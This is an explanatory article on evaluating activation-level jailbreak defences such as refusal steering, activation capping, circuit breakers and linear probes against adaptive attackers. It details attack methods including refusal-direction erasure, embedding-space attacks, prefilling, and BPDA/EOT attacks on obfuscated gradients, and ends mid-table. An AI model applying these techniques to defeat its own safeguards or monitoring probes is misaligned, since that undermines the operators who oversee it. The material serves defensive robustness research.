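# Testing activation-level defences of language models against adaptive attackers

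## What activation-level defences do and what testing them means

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies that offer one to the public usually train it to refuse certain requests, such as help with building a weapon, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that make the model produce what it was trained to refuse. Activation-level defences are meant to counter jailbreaks by working on the model's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes between input and output, rather than only on its input and output text. Some change the activations while the model runs, some only read them and raise an alarm, and some retrain the model so that the activations behind harmful output no longer lead to usable text.

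These defences are already in use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that contributed to detectors now running in Google's public Gemini models. It therefore matters in practice whether such safeguards hold against someone trying to get past them. Researchers test this by attacking the defences, and most of the difficulty is in working out what a failed attack means.

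### Tokens, layers and activations

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80). To the vector at every position, each layer adds the output of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a small neural network, which treats each position separately. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and token is the activation that most of these defences use. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks the next token, and repeats the process with the longer text.

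The defences rely on the observation that some concepts correspond roughly to directions in this space of vectors. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction for refusal in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran a model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations of each group, and subtracted one average from the other. In 13 open chat models, adding the resulting vector to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. One refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. Erasing the direction made the models stop refusing harmful requests.

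A single direction may not fully account for refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) disputes in its title that one direction is enough, and derives a separate direction for each of its data splits. If refusal has several components, a safeguard built on one direction may cover only part of it.

### Steering and clamping

Steering is the simplest use of a direction. If h is an activation and v the chosen direction, the defended model replaces h with

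h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. A defender might take v to be the refusal direction and apply this at every token. The opposite operation removes a component. With v scaled to length one, the dot product h·v measures how far h extends along v, and

h′ = h − (h·v)v

leaves nothing along v while keeping everything at right angles to it.

Constant steering also affects harmless conversations, so many designs make it conditional. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) compares several designs. The simplest always adds the refusal vector. CAST adds it only when the activation's similarity to a benign reference drops below 0.3. AlphaSteer computes a correction that depends on the input, and a fourth design uses a small classifier at an earlier layer to decide whether to inject the vector at a later one. Any such condition gives an attacker a second target, since an input that avoids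 triggering the condition is not steered.

Clamping, or capping, changes an activation only when it strays out of a normal range. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a direction that tracks how far a model is behaving as its default helpful assistant and how far it has slipped into some other character. They cap movement along it with the rule

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

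where τ is the lowest permitted value. Suppose τ is 5. An activation with h·v = 8 gives min(3, 0) = 0 and passes through unchanged. One with h·v = 3 gives −2, so the rule adds 2v and lifts the component back to 5. Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the values they had recorded across many role-played and ordinary answers. They found that capping one layer was not enough, and in Llama 3.3 70B they capped 16 neighbouring layers at once.

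### Circuit breakers

Unlike steering, circuit breakers change the model's weights. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, whose main version is called representation rerouting (RR). The aim is for the model's internal processing to break down once it starts to lead towards harmful output, regardless of the prompt.

Training needs two sets of text. The Circuit Breaker Set contains harmful material, which the team generated with a model that has no refusal training. A model trained to refuse is hard to get into the relevant internal state because it tends to refuse first, so the team deleted the user's harmful request from some examples and kept only the harmful answer. The Retain Set contains examples of what the model should keep doing: ordinary instructional conversations, harmless requests that look dangerous,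 and, for Llama-3, proper refusals.

There are also two copies of the model, the original, which stays frozen, and one in training. A single training step goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch from each set and run both batches through both copies, collecting activations at chosen layers (10 and 20 in the main experiments).
2. On the harmful batch, compute the rerouting loss, ReLU(cos(rep_original, rep_new)). The cosine is 1 when the two copies' activations point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. ReLU replaces negative values with zero.
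3. On the harmless batch, compute the retain loss, ‖rep_original − rep_new‖₂, the plain distance between the two copies' activations.
4. Add the two with weights that shift over time, and adjust the copy in training so as to lower the sum.

At the start, the two copies produce the same activations, so the rerouting loss is at its maximum of 1 and the retain loss is zero. The weights therefore favour rerouting early on. At step t of T, they are α(1 − t/2T) for the rerouting loss and αt/2T for the retain loss, which makes them equal by the end. The ReLU stops the push once harmful activations are at a right angle to their original direction. Without it, the optimiser would keep turning them until they pointed the opposite way. The loss penalises only the old direction and doesn't specify a new one, and in practice generation then breaks down.

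The procedure takes little compute. Zou and colleagues trained only small add-on matrices (LoRA adapters) in the lower layers for 150 steps with 16 examples in each batch, which took 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

The circuit breaker paper describes the result as attack-agnostic, on the grounds that the activations behind a harmful answer do not depend on the trick that elicited it. The main question for anyone testing the method is whether every route to harmful text passes through activations resembling those produced by the Circuit Breaker Set. If some input reaches harmful text through activations that the training never touched, the reasoning fails. The paper's own ablation gives some cause for caution, because protection against a category of harm depended largely on how close that category was to the training data.

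Whether a defence changes the weights or acts at run time affects who can undo it. Circuit breakers change the weights, so they are part of the model file. A steering rule or a detector is extra code around the model, which someone who downloads the model can leave out. However, Arditi and colleagues proved that removing a direction at run time has exactly the same effect as a suitable one-off edit to the weights. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) uses the two forms interchangeably but notes that they belong to different threat models, since the run-time form assumes access to the running system and the weight edit assumes a lasting change to the model.

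### Activation detectors

Detectors, usually called probes, alter nothing in the computation. The simplest is a linear probe, which gives an activation h the score

σ(w·h + b)

where training on labelled examples sets w and b, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If the score passes a threshold, the operator's system steps in: it can refuse, stop the answer midway, or send the conversation to a stronger check.

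Kramár and colleagues apply probes to the user's prompt. Their linear probe averages w·h over all the prompt's tokens at a layer near the middle of the model. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) score the exchange token by token while the model is still answering. During training they average the scores over a sliding window, so that a single odd token cannot get a whole reply flagged.

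A probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running a model, because it reads activations the model computes anyway, whereas having a second language model read every conversation can double the cost. Both teams therefore use a probe to screen all the traffic and pass only the doubtful cases to a more expensive monitor. Kramár and colleagues found that a probe backed by Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the running cost.

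### What a threat model states

No defence stops an attacker who can do anything. For example, someone with write access to the weights can retrain the model. A test therefore needs a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. It adds that a successful attack from outside the stated threat model does not break the defence, though it may be informative.

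For image classifiers the limits are easy to write down. The attacker may change each pixel by at most some small amount ε, so that the picture still shows the same thing to a person. Text offers no such natural limit, and tests of language models mostly let the attacker write whatever they like. What varies is access, and Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels:

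- White-box: the attacker has the architecture and weights, can observe internal states, and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change any internal or output value.
- Black-box with output scores: the attacker can send any input and sees the model's scores or probabilities for the possible outputs, but nothing inside.
- Black-box with text only: the attacker sees the final answer and nothing else, which is the position of an ordinary user of a chat service.

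Small differences in these assumptions can change a result substantially. Arditi and colleagues edited the refusal direction out of Llama-2 7B and tested the model on harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set with its own judge model. With the default system prompt, which contains safety instructions, 22.6% of the answers counted as successful attacks, compared with 79.9% without it. HarmBench's rules require the system prompt, but anyone able to edit the weights could just as easily delete it, so the higher figure is the relevant one for that attacker.

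A useful white-box test of a run-time defence gives the attacker full knowledge of the defended system, including the steering rule and detector, and gradients through all of it, but leaves the defence running. If the attacker could switch the steering off, every steering defence would fail and the test would be uninformative. Few real attackers of a hosted service have this much access, but it is still worth testing because, as Carlini and colleagues put it, robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones, but not the reverse.

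Under Kerckhoffs' principle, which comes from nineteenth-century cryptography, the evaluator should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, even when the attacker can only send text. Methods get published, staff change jobs, and patient users can infer a good deal from a system's behaviour. A defender may still keep a small secret, just as a cipher has a public algorithm and a private key. Carlini and colleagues require that the secret be easy to replace if it leaks and that nobody be able to extract it by querying the system. Fresh random numbers drawn for every query meet both conditions. A steering direction seems a poor candidate because it has to match something real in the model, so the defender cannot replace it with an arbitrary one, and anybody with the weights can closely approximate it from public data.

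Nasr and colleagues extend the principle to resources and give their attacker a large computing budget in all three settings. They want to test whether a defence works at all, and they do not count a few days of rented processor time as a real barrier.

### Why a measured success rate is only a lower bound

The usual yardstick is the attack success rate, or ASR, the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtains harmful output. A judge, either a person or another model, decides what counts. Take N requests, write A(q) for the input that attack A produces for request q, and let S be 1 if the judge finds the resulting output harmful and 0 otherwise. Then

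measured ASR = (1/N) Σ S(q, A(q))

A claim of robustness concerns a different quantity, in which each request meets the best input that the threat model allows:

true ASR = (1/N) Σ max over all allowed a of S(q, a)

The input that A found is one of the allowed inputs, so it can't do better than the maximum. The measured rate is therefore at most the true rate, and the size of the gap is usually unknown. This assumes a sound judge, because one that counts harmless answers as harmful can push the measured rate too high. Since each attack gives only a lower bound, several attacks are best combined by counting a request as a success if any of them succeeds on it. If one attack succeeds on 10 requests in 100 and another on a different 10, the true rate is at least 20%, although the average of the two is 10%.

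Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) made this argument for image classifiers in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. They called the gap between true and measured risk the model's obscurity to a particular attack. Measured risk can be low because few harmful inputs exist, or because the attack is bad at finding the many that do. A developer who keeps adjusting a defence until measured risk falls may therefore only be increasing obscurity.

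Testers cannot try every input, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10^100 different strings of just 20 tokens. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) therefore treats the worst behaviour found by testing inputs as a lower bound on the model's worst possible behaviour. Random sampling can also miss rare failures, and an attacker needs only one. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion.

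One verified successful attack shows that a defence can fail, but a failed attack is evidence of robustness only to the extent that the attack was strong. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack works. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking a more tractable question about any test: would it have found harmful inputs if they existed?

### Static and adaptive attacks

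A static attack is one fixed before the defence was known. The most common form is a file of old jailbreak prompts. Such tests are easy to run and repeatable, and a defence that fails them is plainly inadequate, but passing them is little evidence of how it will handle new prompts. Lu and colleagues report that capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without loss of capability. They measured that reduction on 1,100 prompts sampled from an existing collection of persona jailbreaks, so it is reasonable evidence about those prompts but not about attacks by someone who knows where the cap is set.

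In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies how the defence works and what it leaves uncovered, then designs the attack around that. Running a standard optimisation attack on the defended model produces new prompts, but it optimises an objective designed for other systems. Nasr and colleagues do not count this as adaptive, especially when the computing budget is small. An attack described as "unseen" may not be adaptive either. The word normally means that the defence was not trained on the attack, which makes for a fair test of generalisation, but the attack's designer may not have known about the defence. Zou and colleagues state that when they tested detectors alongside circuit breakers, the attacker did not know the detector was there and did not optimise against it.

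Carlini and colleagues regard tests against an unaware attacker as a bare minimum. Carlini and Wagner used such a test in a 2017 paper, but only to show that some defences failed even that test. The two later regretted not stating that purpose explicitly, and they discourage others from citing the paper to support testing against an unaware attacker.

Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than static ones. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, including circuit breakers, and reached success rates above 90% on most of them, although most had originally reported rates near zero. The increase can also be modest. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tests a defence that turns steering on when a detector fires. Optimising the attack against the complete system raised its success rate from 3.7%, the static figure, to 15.3%. The defence still stopped most attacks,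 though 15.3% is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

Developers of these defences have begun to accept the point. *CounterSteer* (2026), a steering defence against instructions hidden in the material an AI agent reads, says that defences of its kind must pass adaptive, defence-aware evaluation. It limits its main claim to the adaptive attackers its developers tested, and reports a remaining weakness. Kramár and colleagues write that their own detection techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

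## Obfuscated gradients: how image-classifier defences passed their tests and then failed

Researchers' first long experience of defences that passed their developers' tests and then failed came from image classifiers. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. In many of these cases, images that fooled the classifier still existed, and the defence had only stopped the standard attack from finding them. Some of these defences worked on activations, and the same can happen in a language model when an attack relies on gradients.

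### How a gradient attack works

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel and colour channel, and returns a probability for each class. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has changed enough to make the classifier mislabel it, but too little for a person to see any real difference. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, testers often let the attacker change each number by at most ε = 0.031, which is 8 of the 256 brightness levels a pixel can take.

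The attacker needs a loss L(x, y), a number that rises as the classifier becomes less confident in the true label y. Its gradient ∇L shows, for each number in the image, how fast the loss would rise if that number increased. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed as a general-purpose attack, repeats a single step:

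x ← Π(x + α · sign(∇L(x, y)))

α is the step size, "sign" keeps only the direction of each change, and Π clips every value to within ε of where it began. Suppose a pixel value starts at 0.500, α is 0.01 and the gradient stays positive. The value moves to 0.510, 0.520 and 0.530, and then clipping holds it at 0.531. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 of these values, and PGD changes them all at once. On an ordinary network, this lowers accuracy from about 95% to roughly zero.

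Mądry and colleagues gave a good reason to trust PGD as a test. For each of several images, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points within the limit, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. But the argument assumes that following the gradient helps the attacker.

### Spoiling the gradient while the examples remain

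PGD uses only the slope at the current point. If the slope is zero, random or wrong, the attack stays put or moves in unhelpful directions, and the tester records high accuracy. Researchers call this gradient masking. It is one cause of what Uesato and colleagues named obscurity, the gap between true and measured risk.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) introduced the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design necessarily has this effect, as distinct from networks that learn misleading gradients during training. They identified three causes of obfuscated gradients and developed a technique to overcome each.

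### Shattered gradients and the smooth stand-in

A gradient shatters when part of the defended system has no usable derivative, for example because it rounds its input or involves a numerically unstable calculation.

A one-pixel classifier is enough to show the problem. The defence rounds the pixel x to the nearest tenth, giving z, and the classifier computes a score for the correct class:

s(z) = 10(0.57 − z)

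The answer is right as long as s is positive. The pixel starts at 0.52, and the attacker may move it by up to 0.04. Rounding gives z = 0.5 and a score of 0.7, so the answer is right. To find out which way to move, PGD multiplies the slope of the score by the slope of the rounding step. Rounding is flat except where it jumps, so the result is

−10 × 0 = 0

PGD makes no progress, so the tester reports that the classifier is robust. Yet x = 0.56 is within the limit, rounds to 0.6, and gives a score of −0.3, so the classifier gets it wrong.

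Athalye and colleagues' remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the defended system exactly as it is, but when computing the gradient replaces the awkward step with a smooth function of similar shape. Rounding changes its input only a little, so the identity function, with a slope of 1, will do. The gradient becomes

−10 × 1 = −10

and the attacker learns that raising x lowers the score. One step of 0.02 takes the pixel to 0.54, where nothing visible happens because it still rounds to 0.5. The stand-in still gives −10, so the attacker takes another step and reaches 0.56.

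For any preprocessing step g that leaves the image roughly as it was, the rule is

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x)

More generally, the tester can replace any layer that lacks a useful gradient with a similar differentiable function, but only on the backward pass, where the gradient is computed. In the example, an attacker who also removed the rounding from the forward pass would compute s(0.56) = 0.1 and wrongly conclude that no adversarial example exists within the limit. Athalye and colleagues found that using the replacement on both passes against real defences made the attack either completely ineffective or many times weaker.

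JPEG compression, for example, has no useful derivative because it involves rounding, but it returns an image very close to the original. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gets round the missing derivative with a few lines of code that treat compression as the identity function on the backward pass.

For other defences, the attacker needs a purpose-built stand-in. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that on a ten-level scale 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Each entry jumps from 0 to 1 when the pixel value passes a threshold. Athalye and colleagues replaced the jump for level k of l with a gradual ramp, min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1), which let them compute a gradient through the encoding.

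### Random gradients and averaging

Some defences make a random change to the image or the network every time they run, so the gradient varies from run to run. Suppose five runs give slopes of +3, −2, +4, −1 and +1 for the same pixel. An attacker who follows one run at a time moves the pixel the wrong way in two of the five. Averaging the slopes gives +1, so the attacker can move the pixel in a consistent direction.

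This is the idea behind Expectation over Transformation, or EOT. If t is the random change, the attacker aims at the classifier's average output, whose gradient equals the average of the individual gradients:

∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇f(tᵢ(x))

The attacker estimates it from n fresh draws at each step and passes the result to PGD.

One defence that Athalye and colleagues re-tested resized each image to a random size and then padded it with zeros in a random position. Its developers had attacked it using a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, and dismissed an attack over a larger set as "computationally impossible". EOT makes such an attack possible by sampling patterns at each step, which gives a good enough estimate of the gradient without trying them all. Athalye and colleagues' attack succeeded on every image, with success defined as the classifier being wrong ten times out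 of ten.

Averaging cancels random noise but not a consistent error. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes a defence that exploits this by systematically shifting the direction an attacker would infer from the model's output scores. The paper reports that the defence held up against EOT and one other adaptive attack. These results don't show how it would fare against an attack designed to correct for the shift.

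### A re-test that was itself wrong

One of the randomised defences worked directly on activations. *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) proposed randomly dropping activations in each layer, with larger ones more likely to be kept, and scaling up those that remained. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at each step of their attack and reported that accuracy fell to 0%.

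*Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020) showed that the 2018 re-test had attacked a weakened version of the defence. The original defence averaged its answer over many random passes, but the re-implementation left that step out. To match the published accuracy on ordinary images, the re-implementation had to sample twice as many activations per layer as the original paper prescribed. Against the correct version, the 2018 attack reached its chosen wrong class less than half the time, even after more than 10,000 steps.

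Dhillon and Carlini then looked for signs of gradient masking. They ran adversarial images made for the undefended network through the defended one, and 70% succeeded. An attack that ignores the defence shouldn't succeed more often than one with full access to it, so the full-access attack was probably using poor gradients. They switched to a form of BPDA that used the real defence in the forward pass but computed gradients through the network without any dropping. Accuracy fell to 0.1%.

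The 2018 conclusion about this defence was therefore correct, even though the experiment behind it was flawed. Carlini, who had written the faulty re-implementation, took sole responsibility for the error. He and Dhillon note that the error was found only because both teams had published their code. They also warn that BPDA is not a cure-all, because its gradients are deliberately inexact and careless use often weakens an attack.

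### Vanishing and exploding gradients

A third group of defences tries to clean the image in many steps before classifying it. PixelDefend uses a model of natural images to nudge each input towards a more probable image. Defense-GAN uses a generator, a network that turns a short code into an image. It searches for the code whose image is closest to the input and classifies that image.

To differentiate through such a loop, an attacker has to multiply the slopes of all its steps, which can make the gradient too small or too large to be of much use to PGD. A hundred steps that each scale the gradient by 0.8 shrink it to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its original size, while a hundred that each scale it by 1.25 make it about five billion times larger.

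Athalye and colleagues' answer is reparameterisation, a change of variable. Call the cleaning procedure g. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and chosen so that

g(h(z)) = h(z)

In other words, the attacker searches only among images that the cleaning procedure would leave alone. The loop then drops out of the calculation, and the gradient of f(h(z)) is easy to compute. For Defense-GAN, h is the generator itself, and the attacker looks for a code that minimises

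‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

The first term keeps the result close to the original image, the second is small when the classifier is wrong, and c sets the balance between them.

This attack always succeeded against an idealised Defense-GAN with a perfect search, and it needed changes only 1.46 times as large as for an undefended classifier. It failed against the real Defense-GAN because the real search is imperfect and shifts even images that it should leave unchanged, which happened to disrupt the attack. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA, which reduced accuracy to 55%. They used BPDA on PixelDefend from the start, which avoided the loop.

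### Nine defences from one conference

To see how common the problem was, Athalye and colleagues examined the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. There were nine, including a method for detecting adversarial images that its developers had not proposed as a defence. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially, all within the threat models the developers had chosen. The figures below give the share of images classified correctly under attack, with ε at 0.031.

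| Defence | Cause of the bad gradient | Developers' figure | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | Random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | 46% | 9% |

All nine papers argued that their defences were robust to adaptive white-box attacks. The PixelDefend team had considered an attack on the complete system but ruled it out because they expected the gradients to vanish and the attack to need too much computation. As with random resizing, the developers took a problem with one way of computing the attack as evidence that the attack could not work.

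### Warning signs

A tester can often notice that gradients are failing before knowing why. Athalye and colleagues list five symptoms:

- An attack that takes a single gradient step does better than one that takes many.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change succeeds on fewer than 100% of images.
- Random sampling within the limit finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
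- Raising the limit does not raise the success rate.

The third check, running an attack with no limit on how much it can change the image, is the easiest to apply. Such an attack could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a lorry, so if it still fails, it must be searching badly. The Defense-GAN paper tested its strongest model with an unlimited attack, which succeeded less than 5% of the time.

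A limit of 0.5 is large enough for a version of this check. Every pixel lies between 0 and 1, so the attacker can move all of them to 0.5 and turn any image into the same grey square. A classifier can give that square only one label, so its accuracy under attack should be at most 10% on a balanced set of ten classes. The developers of a defence based on error-correcting codes nevertheless reported almost 40% accuracy at this limit. They cited the fall in accuracy as the limit grew as evidence against gradient masking.

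In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues traced that result to a chain of logarithms and exponentials in the code that made the gradients numerically unstable. They removed the unnecessary steps, used a better-behaved loss and restarted the attack several times. At the usual perturbation limit of 0.031, accuracy fell from the reported 57% to below 5%.

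Developers now run some of these checks themselves. *DRIFT* (2025) measured the size of its image defence's gradients and compared them with the actual change in loss over small steps, and the two agreed closely. This is good evidence that the gradients are correct near the image, but gradients that are correct there can still fail to lead to misclassified images further away. Athalye and colleagues say their list may not cover every case of masking.

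### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defences evaluated against adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences to cover a range of strategies, and got past all of them. Their attacks needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than the ones the developers had tried. The original tests had various weaknesses, several of them mundane.

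Some attacks had stopped too early. One defence trained several networks together and encouraged their predictions to differ, and its developers reported 48% accuracy after attacks of ten steps. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, accuracy fell to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250, and 7% with three attempts per image. They then added a different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original, and after a few repeats accuracy fell to zero.

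Other attacks handled only part of the defence. ME-Net discards random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. Its developers used BPDA for the reconstruction step but did not average over the random choices. Their attack left 35% accuracy, which fell to 15% when Tramèr and colleagues added this averaging (EOT). Another randomised defence blends each input with other images. Its developers averaged only the finished results of several failed attacks. Tramèr and colleagues computed gradients through the blending step itself, and accuracy dropped from about 57% to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same network without the defence.

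A subtler mistake is to optimise the wrong quantity. In one classifier, each class had its own scoring network and the highest score decided the label. The developers' attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes, but it could do that by raising all the scores equally, which leaves the label unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent because even maximising it perfectly may not produce a successful attack. Their own attack targeted one wrong class at a time and maximised its lead over the other classes. Accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, a smaller drop of the kind that might occur when a defence works but less well than claimed.

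The k-winners-take-all defence, the most deliberate case of masking, also worked on activations. It keeps the k largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which activations survive, so the loss jumps. The defence's designers intended these jumps to make the gradient useless to attackers, and they reported 50% accuracy under attack for a version combined with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each step of their attack, which reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

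Many of the developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without working out what the new defence required. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that this still happens with defences against model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model. Developers changed the gradients that the attacks depend on but kept testing with fixed attacks and settings, so some of the apparent privacy came from the attacks failing.

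### Whether adaptive attacks can be automated

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no automated tool can evaluate a defence comprehensively. They argue that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. AutoAttack, the best automated suite at the time, had been run on four of the defences they studied. On two of those, it succeeded only partially, while their own attacks succeeded completely.

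The argument applies most clearly to a fixed procedure. A language-model agent that reads a defence's description and code and then writes an attack is closer to a human tester. In 2025, Carlini, Rando and colleagues tested such agents on 51 implementations of published defences and 24 that teachers had rewritten to be easy to analyse. The best agent on the published code broke 21% of those defences. A different agent broke 75% of the rewritten defences but only 13% of the published ones, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in coping with messy research code. The agents used models available in early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what later models can do.

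### What survived

Of the nine ICLR defences, two did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and both were forms of adversarial training. The main one is the method of Mądry and colleagues, which puts the attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss on the worst version of each image that the attacker could produce:

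min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

For each batch of images, the developer runs PGD against the current network and trains on the adversarial images PGD finds. When the weights change, the old adversarial images may stop working, so PGD has to find new ones. Circuit-breaker training doesn't include this search, because it uses a fixed collection of harmful text.

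Mądry and colleagues reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their strongest attack, and 89% on MNIST, an easier set of handwritten digits. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% on CIFAR-10 and could not invalidate the claim. They noted that Mądry and colleagues had checked for all five warning signs.

This was a much more modest success than many of the broken defences had claimed. The classifier still gets more than half of the CIFAR-10 images wrong under attack. The protection also applies mainly to the kind of change used in training. A network trained against small changes to every pixel gains only limited robustness against attacks limited in another way, such as by a cap on the total change across the image. The figure also isn't backed by a proof, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that there could be isolated images, much worse for the classifier, that PGD never finds.

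Mucsányi and colleagues calculate that adversarial training with T attack steps per batch takes at least T + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, so seven steps take at least eight times as much. The network must also be considerably larger than one that only has to classify ordinary images.

The result also depends on training against a strong attack. Thermometer encoding's developers had trained against an attack that worked poorly on the encoding. In the re-test, thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 30% accuracy, compared with about 50% for adversarial training alone, so adding the encoding made the classifier easier to attack. Tramèr and colleagues found the same with ME-Net, whose adversarially trained version kept 32% accuracy, compared with more than 40% for the same network without ME-Net's preprocessing.

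## Embedding-space tests and the re-testing of circuit breakers

PGD can raise a pixel from 0.500 to 0.510, but tokens are discrete and cannot be changed by such small amounts. Anyone who runs a language model on their own computer can avoid this problem by skipping the token-embedding lookup and feeding in any vectors they choose, including ones that match no token. An embedding-space attack uses gradients to search over these inputs. In 2024, a re-test with such an attack raised the measured success rate against two circuit-breaker models from 15.7% and 9.6% to 100% by correcting fairly ordinary weaknesses in the original test.

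### What the attack optimises

Take a harmful request x with embeddings E(x), and place after it a block A of S free vectors, each containing d numbers. Let y be an affirmative opening, a short phrase in which the model agrees to help. The tester keeps the model's weights fixed and looks for the block that makes this opening most probable:

min over A of −Σ log p(yⱼ | E(x), A, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

The sum runs over the tokens of y. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, proposed the attack as a threat to openly released models. It exploits the fact that a model that starts its response by agreeing tends to go on and answer. The objective covers only this opening, so the model must still produce the harmful content itself. A low loss is therefore only a sign that harmful output may follow, and the tester must generate the rest of the answer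 and judge it.

Searching over continuous embeddings is much easier than searching over real tokens. Suppose each embedding were a single number, the vocabulary had three tokens at −1, 0.2 and 1.5, and the loss were (a − 0.9)². Starting from 0.2, a continuous search follows the slope to 0.9, where the loss is zero. A token search can only choose among the three tokens, and the best one, 1.5, has a loss of 0.36. The slope at 0.2 also predicts the loss at a point as distant as 1.5 poorly, so the tester has to run the model on each candidate token to find its loss.

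In a real model the difference is far larger. Llama-3-8B uses embeddings of 4,096 numbers, so 20 free vectors hold 81,920 numbers, and a tester can work out how to adjust all of them with one gradient calculation. Testers usually set no limit on how far the vectors may move, whereas attacks on images are restricted to a distance ε. Every string of tokens is also a block of vectors, so the best block, if the tester can find it, must do at least as well as the best string of the same length.

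The 2023 attack made the chat version of Llama-2-7B produce the target opening for every request. It took an average of 8.8 forward and backward passes through the model, several orders of magnitude fewer than token searches needed. Some of the answers weren't useful because the model got stuck repeating a phrase. A follow-up paper, *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024), compared five ways of updating the vectors. The most stable was signed gradient descent, which is PGD's update without the clipping.

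### The original test of circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues added circuit breakers to two open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tested them on HarmBench requests. They had chosen the training settings using static attack prompts from HarmBench's validation set. For comparison, they included R2D2, a Mistral model adversarially trained against GCG, a white-box attack that uses gradients to choose which tokens to swap.

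The other attacks varied in the access they needed. "Manual" means jailbreaks written by people. AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, PAIR has another language model rewrite the request repeatedly, and TAP-Transfer also writes prompts automatically. The multilingual attack translates requests into six languages. Prefilling means the tester writes the first words of the model's answer. The activation attack adds or subtracts directions linked to refusal while the model runs. The figures are attack success rates in per cent.

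| Attack | Mistral | R2D2 | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama-3 | Llama-3 with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Manual | 77.4 | 14.2 | 6.8 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
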